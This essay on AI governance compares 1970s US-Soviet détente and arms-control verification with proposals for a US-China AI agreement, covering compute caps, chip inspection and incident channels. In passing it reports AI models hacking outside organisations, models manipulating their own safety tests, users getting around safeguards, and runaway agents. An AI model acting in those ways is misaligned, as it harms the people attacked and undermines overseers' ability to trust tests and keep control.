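# Cold War détente as a model for a US-China "AI détente"

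## What détente was, and who wants one for AI

Détente was the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1969 to 1979. The two states remained rivals throughout and kept building weapons and backing opposite sides in other countries' wars, but they also signed agreements on nuclear missiles, accidents at sea, European borders and trade. The word is French for "relaxation", and Siegelbaum's *Détente* traces its use in diplomacy back at least to the early twentieth century. Since 2023, several American writers have argued that the United States and China need something similar for artificial intelligence. Others think the comparison is wrong or the goal is a bad one.

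The policy's main author on the American side was Henry Kissinger, national security adviser to President Richard Nixon and later secretary of state. In September 1974 he defined détente for the Senate as "the search for a more constructive relationship with the Soviet Union" (Department of State 1974). He called it a continuing process with no end point and said it should not depend on Soviet good intentions. The United States would resist Soviet pressure and reward moderate behaviour. Niall Ferguson stresses in *Kissinger and the True Meaning of Détente* (2024) that friendship was never part of the policy. Ferguson is Kissinger's official biographer and the most persistent advocate of a détente with China, so he is an interested party when he judges the 1970s.

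### The agreements, 1969 to 1979

Much of the early progress came through a private channel between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, recalls that their exchanges became almost daily. The main dates are these:

- **November 1969:** The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open.
- **September 1971:** The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France settle the terms of access to West Berlin.
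- **May 1972:** Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, meet in Moscow and sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limits defences against missiles, and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. Their governments also sign an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea and publish a statement of principles.
- **October 1972:** A trade agreement promises Soviet goods normal US tariffs.
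- **June 1973:** The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War commits both governments to restraint toward each other and toward third countries.
- **November 1974:** President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agree on the outline of a second SALT treaty.
- **August 1975:** Thirty-five states sign the Helsinki Final Act, which pairs acceptance of Europe's postwar borders with promises on human rights.
- **June 1979:** President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II, with ceilings on missiles and bombers.
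- **December 1979:** Soviet troops invade Afghanistan.

### Why both governments wanted it

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about 5,100 deliverable nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 300, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* (2013). Soviet leaders resolved never to be in that position again. By 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, though fewer warheads.

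In his 1974 statement, Kissinger explained why Washington did not race back into the lead. Each side could already destroy the other, and neither would let its rival pull clearly ahead, so every round of building would end in roughly the same balance, with larger forces and at a higher cost. Kissinger thought the United States would probably come out of such a race with an edge, but he could not see what use it would be. Money was also a constraint, because the Vietnam War was consuming the defence budget, Congress did not want new missiles, and the economy was weak. Ferguson describes détente as, among other things, a way for a tired country to gain time.

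Soviet leaders had different reasons for wanting détente. The Soviet Union and China, once allies, had fallen out so badly that their troops fought on the border in 1969. Brezhnev was moving forces east, and a quieter Europe made that easier. When Nixon began seeking better relations with China in 1971, Moscow had another reason to stay on decent terms with Washington. Soviet leaders also wanted recognition. Siegelbaum treats détente as the end point of a policy, dating from the mid-1950s, that sought formal Western acceptance of peaceful coexistence and of the Soviet Union as a military equal. They also wanted trade, credit and Western technology for an economy burdened by enormous military spending. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later put that spending at 25 to 30 percent of national output in some years.

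Kissinger tried to turn these wants into bargaining power through "linkage", which meant making progress on one issue depend on Soviet conduct on another. For instance, trade and arms talks would move faster if Moscow helped the United States get out of Vietnam. He hoped the Soviet Union would acquire a stake in the agreements as a whole and hesitate to break them.

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, saw the bargain differently. Ferguson quotes a report it received in 1971, which recommended using the American interest in talks to advance Soviet aims while avoiding a direct clash. In 1975 the Soviet government said publicly that détente did not rule out support for "national liberation" struggles abroad. The two sides therefore understood détente somewhat differently, and the difference first showed in Africa.

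### How it ended

In 1975 the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in the civil war that followed Angola's independence, and the side they backed gained the advantage. Kissinger warned that November that such interventions would threaten the rest of the US-Soviet relationship, but Congress would not fund the other side in Angola, so he had little to back up the warning. In 1977 and 1978 Soviet arms and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia defeat Somalia in the Horn of Africa. CVCE (2011), a Luxembourg centre for European history, lists Soviet policy in Africa, along with Afghanistan, as a cause of the cooling between the superpowers.

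Meanwhile, the policy was losing support at home. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, attacked the missile freeze for allowing the Soviet Union more launchers and held up the trade deal over Jewish emigration. Ronald Reagan ran against Ford for the 1976 Republican nomination on a promise to scrap détente, and that March Ford banned the word from his campaign. The same year, Team B, a panel of outside analysts appointed by the CIA's director, concluded that Soviet leaders sought nuclear superiority. The evidence is still mixed. Senior Soviet officers told interviewers after the Cold War that their leadership had given up on winning a nuclear war by the early 1970s, but Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the aim had been supremacy.

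SALT II went to the Senate in this mood. On 17 December 1979 Carter was still answering senators' doubts about Soviet strength and the treaty's terms in his *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979). About a week later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay the floor debate. The White House (1980) said the treaty still served American security but the invasion had made considering it "inappropriate at this time". The Senate never voted on the treaty.

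The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* says the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan "further eroded" the treaty's chances, which half a year of debate had already worn down. Nothing in SALT II concerned Afghanistan, and no one had accused Moscow of breaking the treaty by invading, but the invasion finished the agreements politically. Even so, both governments kept broadly to the unratified limits into the mid-1980s, through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

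Whether this record counts as failure depends on what détente was for. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought Soviet leaders had used it as cover for shifting the balance of power. Ferguson replies that it helped to prevent a world war, and cites the political scientist Harvey Starr, who found that cooperative acts between the superpowers rose markedly relative to hostile ones under Nixon. Starr's finding is evidence of better behaviour, but it doesn't cover Angola, which came after Nixon left office in August 1974.

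The obvious candidate for an outside crisis today is Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its own. Ferguson has worried about it for years, though he compares it to Cuba in 1962, except that this time the communist state would blockade a nearby island and the United States would have to run the blockade. On that view, détente should come before the crisis and prevent it. Afghanistan suggests that an agreement already in place might not survive such a crisis. Taiwan is also more directly relevant to an AI agreement than Afghanistan was to an agreement on missiles, because its factories make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. After his Beijing summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in May 2026, President Donald Trump said he had made "no commitment either way" on the island. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan* treats a pending US arms package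 for Taiwan as the first real test of the summit.

### From missiles to AI

The proposal to apply this history to AI began with Kissinger himself. A few weeks before his death in November 2023, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). The essay does not use the word "détente" and draws a narrower lesson from the Cold War, that two enemies racing to build a terrible technology still found "islands of shared interests". Both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading to other states or to terrorists, and to avoid a war by mistake. Kissinger and Allison argued that because only the United States and China could then train the most advanced AI models, the two had a brief chance to set limits together.

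Kissinger and Allison dismiss grander schemes. Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for abolishing it, and the psychologist Gary Marcus for a global governing body. They see these as repeating nuclear-era proposals that failed because each asked leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. Their example is the 1946 US plan to hand all atomic weapons to a UN authority, which the Soviet Union rejected outright.

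They also acknowledge where the nuclear comparison fails. Private companies, not governments, build AI. An adversary can count missiles, but AI is digital and its progress is hard to observe from outside. Arms control also took decades, and AI is moving too fast to allow that. Given these differences, their proposal is modest. Joe Biden and Xi should talk privately about the risks each saw and what each was doing about them, and an advisory group of scientists from both countries should prepare further rounds. Formal negotiations and an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would come later. Biden and Xi did meet in California that November. The first official US-China talks on AI followed in Geneva in 2024 and achieved little.

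The word came from Ferguson, who had been urging Washington to "dust off that dirty word détente" with China since June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared (Goldman, 2022, *Two Kinds of Détente*). His 2024 essay listed AI among the subjects to negotiate, along with trade, climate change and space. By June 2026 he had made AI the foundation of the détente he proposed.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, starts from two races that he considers barely controlled. One is among a handful of American companies, the other between the United States and China. Money, chips, electricity and the supply of engineers all limit the pace. Regulation, in the United States, did not. (That part dated fast. Within weeks the Trump administration was keeping two powerful models off the market while it assessed their risks.)

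Ferguson takes the threats of mass unemployment and a financial crash seriously, but he fears war most. China generates plenty of electricity and builds data centres quickly, but it trails in advanced chips and in the quality of its best models. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It found one in a widely trusted operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos, and China had no equivalent model.

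Ferguson cites the atomic monopoly of August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. President Harry Truman did not exploit it by attacking. Ferguson doubts that Xi can count on the same restraint from Washington now, and a weaker power that expects a crippling cyberattack has a reason to strike first. The obvious target would be Taiwan and its chip factories. China might not need to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over that.

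He proposes a détente based on an arms control agreement that covers AI. He notes that Soviet leaders would not negotiate until they had caught up, whereas China should want to talk because it is behind. The United States also has reasons for restraint, he says, because the war with Iran ran down its stocks of key munitions and interest on its debt now exceeds its defence budget. The two governments would then use their joint lead to keep models at the level of Mythos away from everyone else, through a non-proliferation regime like the one that grew out of the 1968 nuclear treaty. American AI companies would commit to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

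The argument relies heavily on the monopoly comparison, which is weak. Ferguson himself calls it "admittedly imperfect". The atomic monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Those four years also produced no détente, only the failed UN plan that Kissinger and Allison describe. Ferguson also does not say what either side would cap under the central agreement, or how the other would check.

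### How broad a détente

People who invoke détente for AI want different things from it. Ferguson's non-proliferation regime is about who gets dangerous models, while the AI policy analyst Jeremie Harris, a well-known China hawk, is more concerned with pace. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, by the journalist Robert Wright, reports Harris's argument from July 2026 that the US government has good reason to hold new models back for testing, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards on powerful ones. But routine delays would give China time to catch up. Harris concludes that Washington must either reach an enforceable treaty or sabotage China's AI industry by means short of open war. He finds the second option bad enough to take a treaty seriously, even though he calls verification "very hard".

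Wright welcomes the conclusion but thinks it does not go far enough. Safety-minded hawks often argue that the United States could make deals with China despite distrusting it, as it did on arms with the Soviet Union. Wright doubts that such "surgical" deals will keep anyone safe as AI advances. He expects the two countries to need increasingly detailed coordination, within deep economic, scientific and cultural ties. Those ties would help each country check on the other, because people who work and trade together notice things that inspectors miss. He calls this "organic transparency". His proposal amounts to rapprochement, a much warmer relationship than Kissinger had in mind.

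Just before the May summit, Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable" in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He also rejected any trade of advanced chips for Chinese safety promises, but he still wanted talks. When the two sides met in Geneva, the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Since then, Chinese laboratories had begun testing for extreme risks themselves, with results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his own company's. Singer proposed that the two sides compare methods of testing models but withhold any techniques or biological data that could help an attacker. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How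 the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, proposed even narrower talks, in which the two sides would exchange technical practices without negotiating anything.

Some critics object to the diplomacy itself. The Reagan Foundation's *Slouching Toward Beijing* warns that frequent summits tempt Washington to delay arms sales and export controls to avoid spoiling the next meeting. *Confronting Another Axis* (2024) draws its comparison from the years before détente, arguing that China's talk of coexistence resembles Nikita Khrushchev's in the late 1950s, which was a prelude to heightened confrontation.

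The two governments have so far dealt only with narrow issues. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The history of the 1970s does not settle whether narrow cooperation can last without the wider ties Wright wants. Kissinger told the Senate in 1974 that a broad web of agreements would keep any single one from being "vulnerable to the next crisis", which is close to Wright's view. That web failed in 1979. The SALT II limits outlived it, which supports Singer's view, but nobody knows whether the US and the Soviet Union would have negotiated those limits without the wider agreements.

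## SALT and the ABM Treaty: limits that satellites could check

The missile agreements were the core of détente, and advocates of an AI agreement borrow from them more than from anything else in the period. SALT I, signed in 1972, consisted of the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers. SALT II followed in 1979. The limits in all three agreements applied mostly to large objects that satellites could photograph, such as silos, submarines and radars.

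| Agreement | What it counted | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Interceptors | 200 at two sites; from the 1974 protocol, 100 at one | Same |
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| | Submarine missile launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| SALT II (1979) | All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | Same |
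| | Launchers of missiles with several warheads | 1,200 | Same |
| | Land-based launchers among those 1,200 | 820 | Same |

### What the treaties limited

An anti-ballistic missile system uses radars to track incoming warheads and interceptors to destroy them. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972; text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol limited each to one of the two. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States defended a site in North Dakota and dismantled it in 1976, according to PNND's *ABM Treaty*. Neither side could put defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, which made them poorly suited to guiding interceptors in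 defence of the interior.

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences partly because they can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one of them builds 100 interceptors. Against a full attack, the interceptors are almost useless. But if their owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the other side's warheads, only 100 are left for retaliation, and the interceptors might stop most of those. Interceptors therefore give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and in a crisis both governments know it. The other side would probably respond by building more warheads. The treaty's preamble gives this as a reason for the limits, which would help in "curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

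The Interim Agreement was a stopgap while negotiators worked on a fuller one. Either side could add submarine launchers only by scrapping older ones. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* explains that Nixon accepted the lower numbers because American missiles were more accurate and the United States had more long-range bombers, which the freeze did not cover.

The agreement also left out mobile missiles. According to Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States wanted to ban them because they are hard to verify, and the Soviet Union refused. The American delegation could only declare that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The two delegations failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the Americans issued their own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union.

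### How each side checked

The Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared espionage, so no inspectors visited missile silos (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Each government relied on its "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and sensors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's systems or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The ban on concealment exempted existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

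Disputes went to a Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise suspicious activity and offer information to explain its own. Under SALT II, the commission would also keep an agreed count of each side's weapons, and each government would report at least twice a year on what it had dismantled.

Satellites cannot detect how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. SALT II therefore counted launchers by type, as set out in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Any launcher of a type developed and tested for missiles with several warheads counted as a launcher of such missiles, whatever it actually held. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already flight-tested on that type.

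Satellites caught a Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty in 1983, when the United States found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989.

### What escaped

SALT I limited the number of missile launchers just as launchers were becoming a poor measure of strength. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying a missile with three warheads, each aimed at its own target, a technology known as MIRV ("multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle"). By 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union each had roughly 2,200 warheads on their land-based missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010). By 1980 the American figure had not changed, but the Soviet Union had 5,630 warheads on about 1,400 missiles.

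MIRVs brought back the danger that the ABM Treaty was meant to reduce. If an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five silos, which also makes that missile a tempting target. In *A New Approach to Arms Control* (Time, 1983), Kissinger conceded that multiple warheads had been making the SALT approach obsolete.

Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the growth in warheads to the talks, because a limit on launchers gave each side a reason to load more warheads onto each one. That fits the Soviet buildup better than the American one, since the United States flight-tested its first MIRV system in 1968, before SALT opened. In an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later called MIRVs a low-cost "hedge" against Soviet missile defences. The United States kept its MIRVs even after the ABM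 Treaty removed most of that justification.

SALT II finally capped the number of warheads on land-based missiles, but at a high level. It allowed each country up to ten warheads on each of 820 land-based launchers, or 8,200 in total. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008) reports that some American intelligence estimates projected 14,000 Soviet warheads by the mid-1980s. The cap was far below that projection but well above what the Soviet Union had in 1980.

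The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but had no inspections. Satellites were little help, because a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union violated the convention with a large secret weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted when he was Russian president (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

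The Soviet government broadly kept to the missile limits while ignoring the germ-weapons ban in the same years. The difference in how well compliance could be checked is probably only part of the explanation, since Soviet leaders also had more than enough missiles. But it is a reason not to base an AI agreement on promises alone.

### What an AI agreement would limit

Current American proposals mostly stop short of a treaty. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside organisations. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts at "pacing", meaning agreed limits on how fast the most capable AI develops. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to raise this with China at talks planned for September.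 It wanted the two sides to do five things:

- open an emergency line for AI safety concerns;
- define a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down;
- set up a working group on pacing;
- publish their research on keeping AI under human control;
- have Trump and Xi issue a joint statement.

The proposal does not specify what would slow down or by how much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, had already rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

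Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests negotiating when to slow AI development instead of setting a permanent speed limit. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models getting better at manipulating their own safety tests. If the signs appeared, the governments would slow or stop specified work. They would still have to agree that a sign had appeared, which could be difficult. The SALT delegations could not agree on what made a missile heavy, even though missiles are easier to measure than these signs.

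Finke's proposal is closer to SALT because it sets a numerical limit. NATO members, China and any other signatories would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. The cap would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

Under Finke's agreement, any party could leave on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. The ABM Treaty had a similar clause with six months' notice, which the United States gave in December 2001 before withdrawing the following June. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up and began building, the signatories would have time to respond.

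Finke accepts that a compute cap would not stop progress, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. The cap would not limit how much a developer gets out of each computing operation, just as the cap on launchers did not limit how many MIRV warheads each one carried.

### A worked example

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. If a single training run were capped at 10^26 operations, a run at the cap would need about 29,000 of these chips to finish in that time. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw some 40 megawatts.

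Suppose better algorithms make training four times as efficient. A developer could then build an equally capable model in the same time with about 7,200 chips and 10 megawatts. Even without better algorithms, 7,200 chips would finish the original run in 400 days.

Satellite images can reveal a building that uses 10 megawatts, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Large legal sites are an even bigger problem because a one-gigawatt data centre could power about 700,000 of these chips, enough to complete the whole 10^26 run in about four days. To gain much by breaking the SALT limits, a country had to build many new silos or submarines over several years, in view of satellites, whereas it could break a compute cap within a week at a known data centre.

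### Looking inside the building

Proposals for checking AI limits therefore go beyond satellites. Governments could record who owns advanced chips and where they are. Inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips and look for tampering. Developers could keep records of their training runs, including periodic copies of the model, and inspectors could rerun short stretches of the training to check that the records are accurate. Devices built into the chips could log what the chips compute. In a more ambitious version that Finke mentions, each signatory would hold a key to the others' chips and could halt their AI development by withholding it.

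Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, these checks would be no harder than the ones nuclear inspectors already carry out. Baker roughly estimated that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those states accept for nuclear non-proliferation, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. That preparation is substantial and includes inventing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data, and building a limited inspection system that governments could later expand.

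By late 2026 no government had used any of these checks to verify a limit on another country's AI, because no such limit existed. Inspection has long been used in the nuclear field, but rival states have no comparable experience with training records or on-chip devices. American export controls have come closest to testing chip accounting, with poor results. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Export controls, however, are imposed on buyers against their wishes, whereas a treaty would require both governments to disclose their records.

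Inspecting sites from the inside creates a problem that satellites largely avoided. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the country being monitored, and that often no arrangement does both. In 1972 each side could already count the other's silos from orbit, so the treaties revealed little new information. An inspector who sees enough to verify an AI training run might also learn how to copy the model or sabotage the site. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Jeffrey Ding's related finding that, in past nuclear safety cooperation, help with the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

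*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, extends the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. It considers how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both features, such as AI, are the hardest to limit.

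Negotiators have sometimes found a way around this. A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors used a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They find no comparable measurement that would reveal a dangerous AI system before it did harm. Verifying the size of a training run is simpler, and Baker's optimism applies mainly to rules on training.

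A cruder solution would be to follow SALT II, which counted every launcher of a given type as having a MIRVed missile. Governments could likewise count every data centre above a certain size as if it were training frontier models, so inspectors would not need to see the software. But the limit would also restrict ordinary commercial AI, a problem the superpowers did not face when they capped missile silos.

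### Does China need to catch up first?

Both governments must want a limit, even one that each side can check. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons when it rejected the 1946 plan for international control. It signed SALT I in 1972, after a buildup that had turned American superiority into parity, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Hatz reports a similar argument that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Ferguson expects the opposite from China, because he sees its weakness as its reason to negotiate.

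The history of MIRVs complicates both views, because the country in the lead was at least part of the obstacle. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper, argues that Nixon and Kissinger pursued MIRVs to regain nuclear superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. Kissinger later wrote that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban. Arms Control Wonk (2009) calls his accounts "a bit disingenuous" and questions why he would only hint at something so important. The two governments did not agree on a MIRV limit until both had the technology.

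Finke puts the American lead in AI at about seven months. A freeze on current positions would preserve that lead, and China would have good reason to refuse it, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. An equal cap on compute would restrain American companies first and give Chinese ones time to catch up. China might well accept such a cap, as Ferguson predicts. The United States would be harder to persuade, because it would have to decide that the danger from uncontrolled AI was worse than losing its lead.

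### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree with Ferguson that China has reason to want limits because it is behind, but they see that as a reason to refuse them. They expect China to sign, cheat, and use the slowdown to catch up, while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They say Germany did the same after the Treaty of Versailles, as did the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

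Dodge and Hochberg also consider AI arms control a "category error", because arms control works by counting weapons and AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could count. In their view, the two countries are really competing over chips, factories, engineers and electricity. They would have the United States and its allies deny China as many of these as possible and move as fast as they can.

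The objection about cheating is serious, though the Biological Weapons Convention supports it better than the examples its proponents give. The record on missile treaties is more mixed. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty at Krasnoyarsk and was caught, but both countries honoured the unratified SALT II until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Wagman argues that verification can be imperfect as long as cheating is likely enough to be discovered, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice. For AI, that would require checks inside data centres, because a large site could break a cap quickly.

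The "category error" argument is weaker. SALT limited launchers, an imperfect stand-in for nuclear capability that both sides could count, and a compute cap would use chips in the same way. Dodge and Hochberg say computing power cannot be inspected or capped, but their policy depends on tracking chips, including those already sold, in a country that is trying to hide them. If that is feasible, counting chips with the owner's cooperation should be easier. Their policy may also work only for a limited time. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect ten only if enforcement improves.

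## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the US-China channel for AI incidents

Several détente agreements set out what each government, or each ship's captain, would do to keep an accident from turning into a war. These agreements, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, did not limit weapons. Everything the United States and China have agreed on AI so far is also a confidence-building measure, so the détente measures are a closer precedent than the missile limits.

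### Accidents and hotlines

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements drafted by working groups at the SALT talks. One of them, the Accident Measures Agreement, addressed the danger that one side would mistake the other's accident for an attack. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems if they created the same risk, and to give notice before firing a missile beyond its own territory toward the other.

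The second agreement, in 1971, improved the hotline by adding two satellite circuits. The original "red telephone," set up in 1963, was actually a teletype link, and its cable ran through several European countries, where workmen had cut it by accident. The link had already proved useful in June 1967, when Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the eastern Mediterranean. Soviet crews could see aircraft taking off from American carriers but could not tell why, so President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the planes were going to help the ship.

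The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War was much vaguer than the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required "urgent consultations" whenever a nuclear conflict seemed possible, but set out no procedure for holding them. Four months later, during the Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev threatened to send troops to Egypt without the United States, and Washington raised the alert level of its forces worldwide without first consulting Moscow. The crisis passed within days, but it is hard to credit the agreement for that.

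### Rules for captains

American and Soviet crews spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in two days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972. Its main rules were practical:

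- Ships shadowing another ship keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots do not stage mock attacks on ships or drop objects near them.
- Ships near each other use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
- Each side gives three to five days' warning of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

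The Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships. The Americans refused, so the agreement left the distance to each captain's judgment. It did not regulate submerged submarines.

When a captain broke the rules, the other navy complained through its attaché in Moscow or Washington. Once a year, admirals from both sides met to review the complaints, often with photographs and film. They kept these meetings private, so neither side had to defend its captains in public.

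American naval officials, including John Lehman, Reagan's hawkish navy secretary, said dangerous incidents became much rarer after the agreement. In October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets manoeuvred around each other in the Mediterranean for weeks without fighting. This is decent evidence that the agreement worked, but not proof, since the navies published no consistent count of incidents and the Soviet navy's growing experience may also have helped. Violations also continued. In 1984 a Soviet carrier fired flares at an American frigate. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over passage through Soviet territorial waters that the agreement had never settled.

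The annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. A quarrel over the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 meeting but did not end the series. The agreement probably lasted because it required little of either government. Neither navy gave up a ship, and the Senate never had to vote on it. It probably also helped that each side could retaliate if harassed, and that the officers who ran the reviews commanded the sailors who would die in a collision.

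The agreement is still in force with Russia, but it has a gap when it comes to uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

In November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to start government talks on AI. The two governments held one round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, a meeting about military uses of AI became an argument about politics and trade because the United States sent experts and China sent diplomats. The two sides issued no joint statement.

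That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Washington had been pressing Beijing to say this publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's. Diplomats had negotiated only when and where to announce it.

Official talks on AI then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent described its purpose more narrowly, as sharing practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

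Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September for the first session. The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's Commerce Ministry presented the session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) says Bessent told reporters that the next round would cover dangers such as runaway AI agents.

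Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | "Established" | Agreed to establish |
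| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
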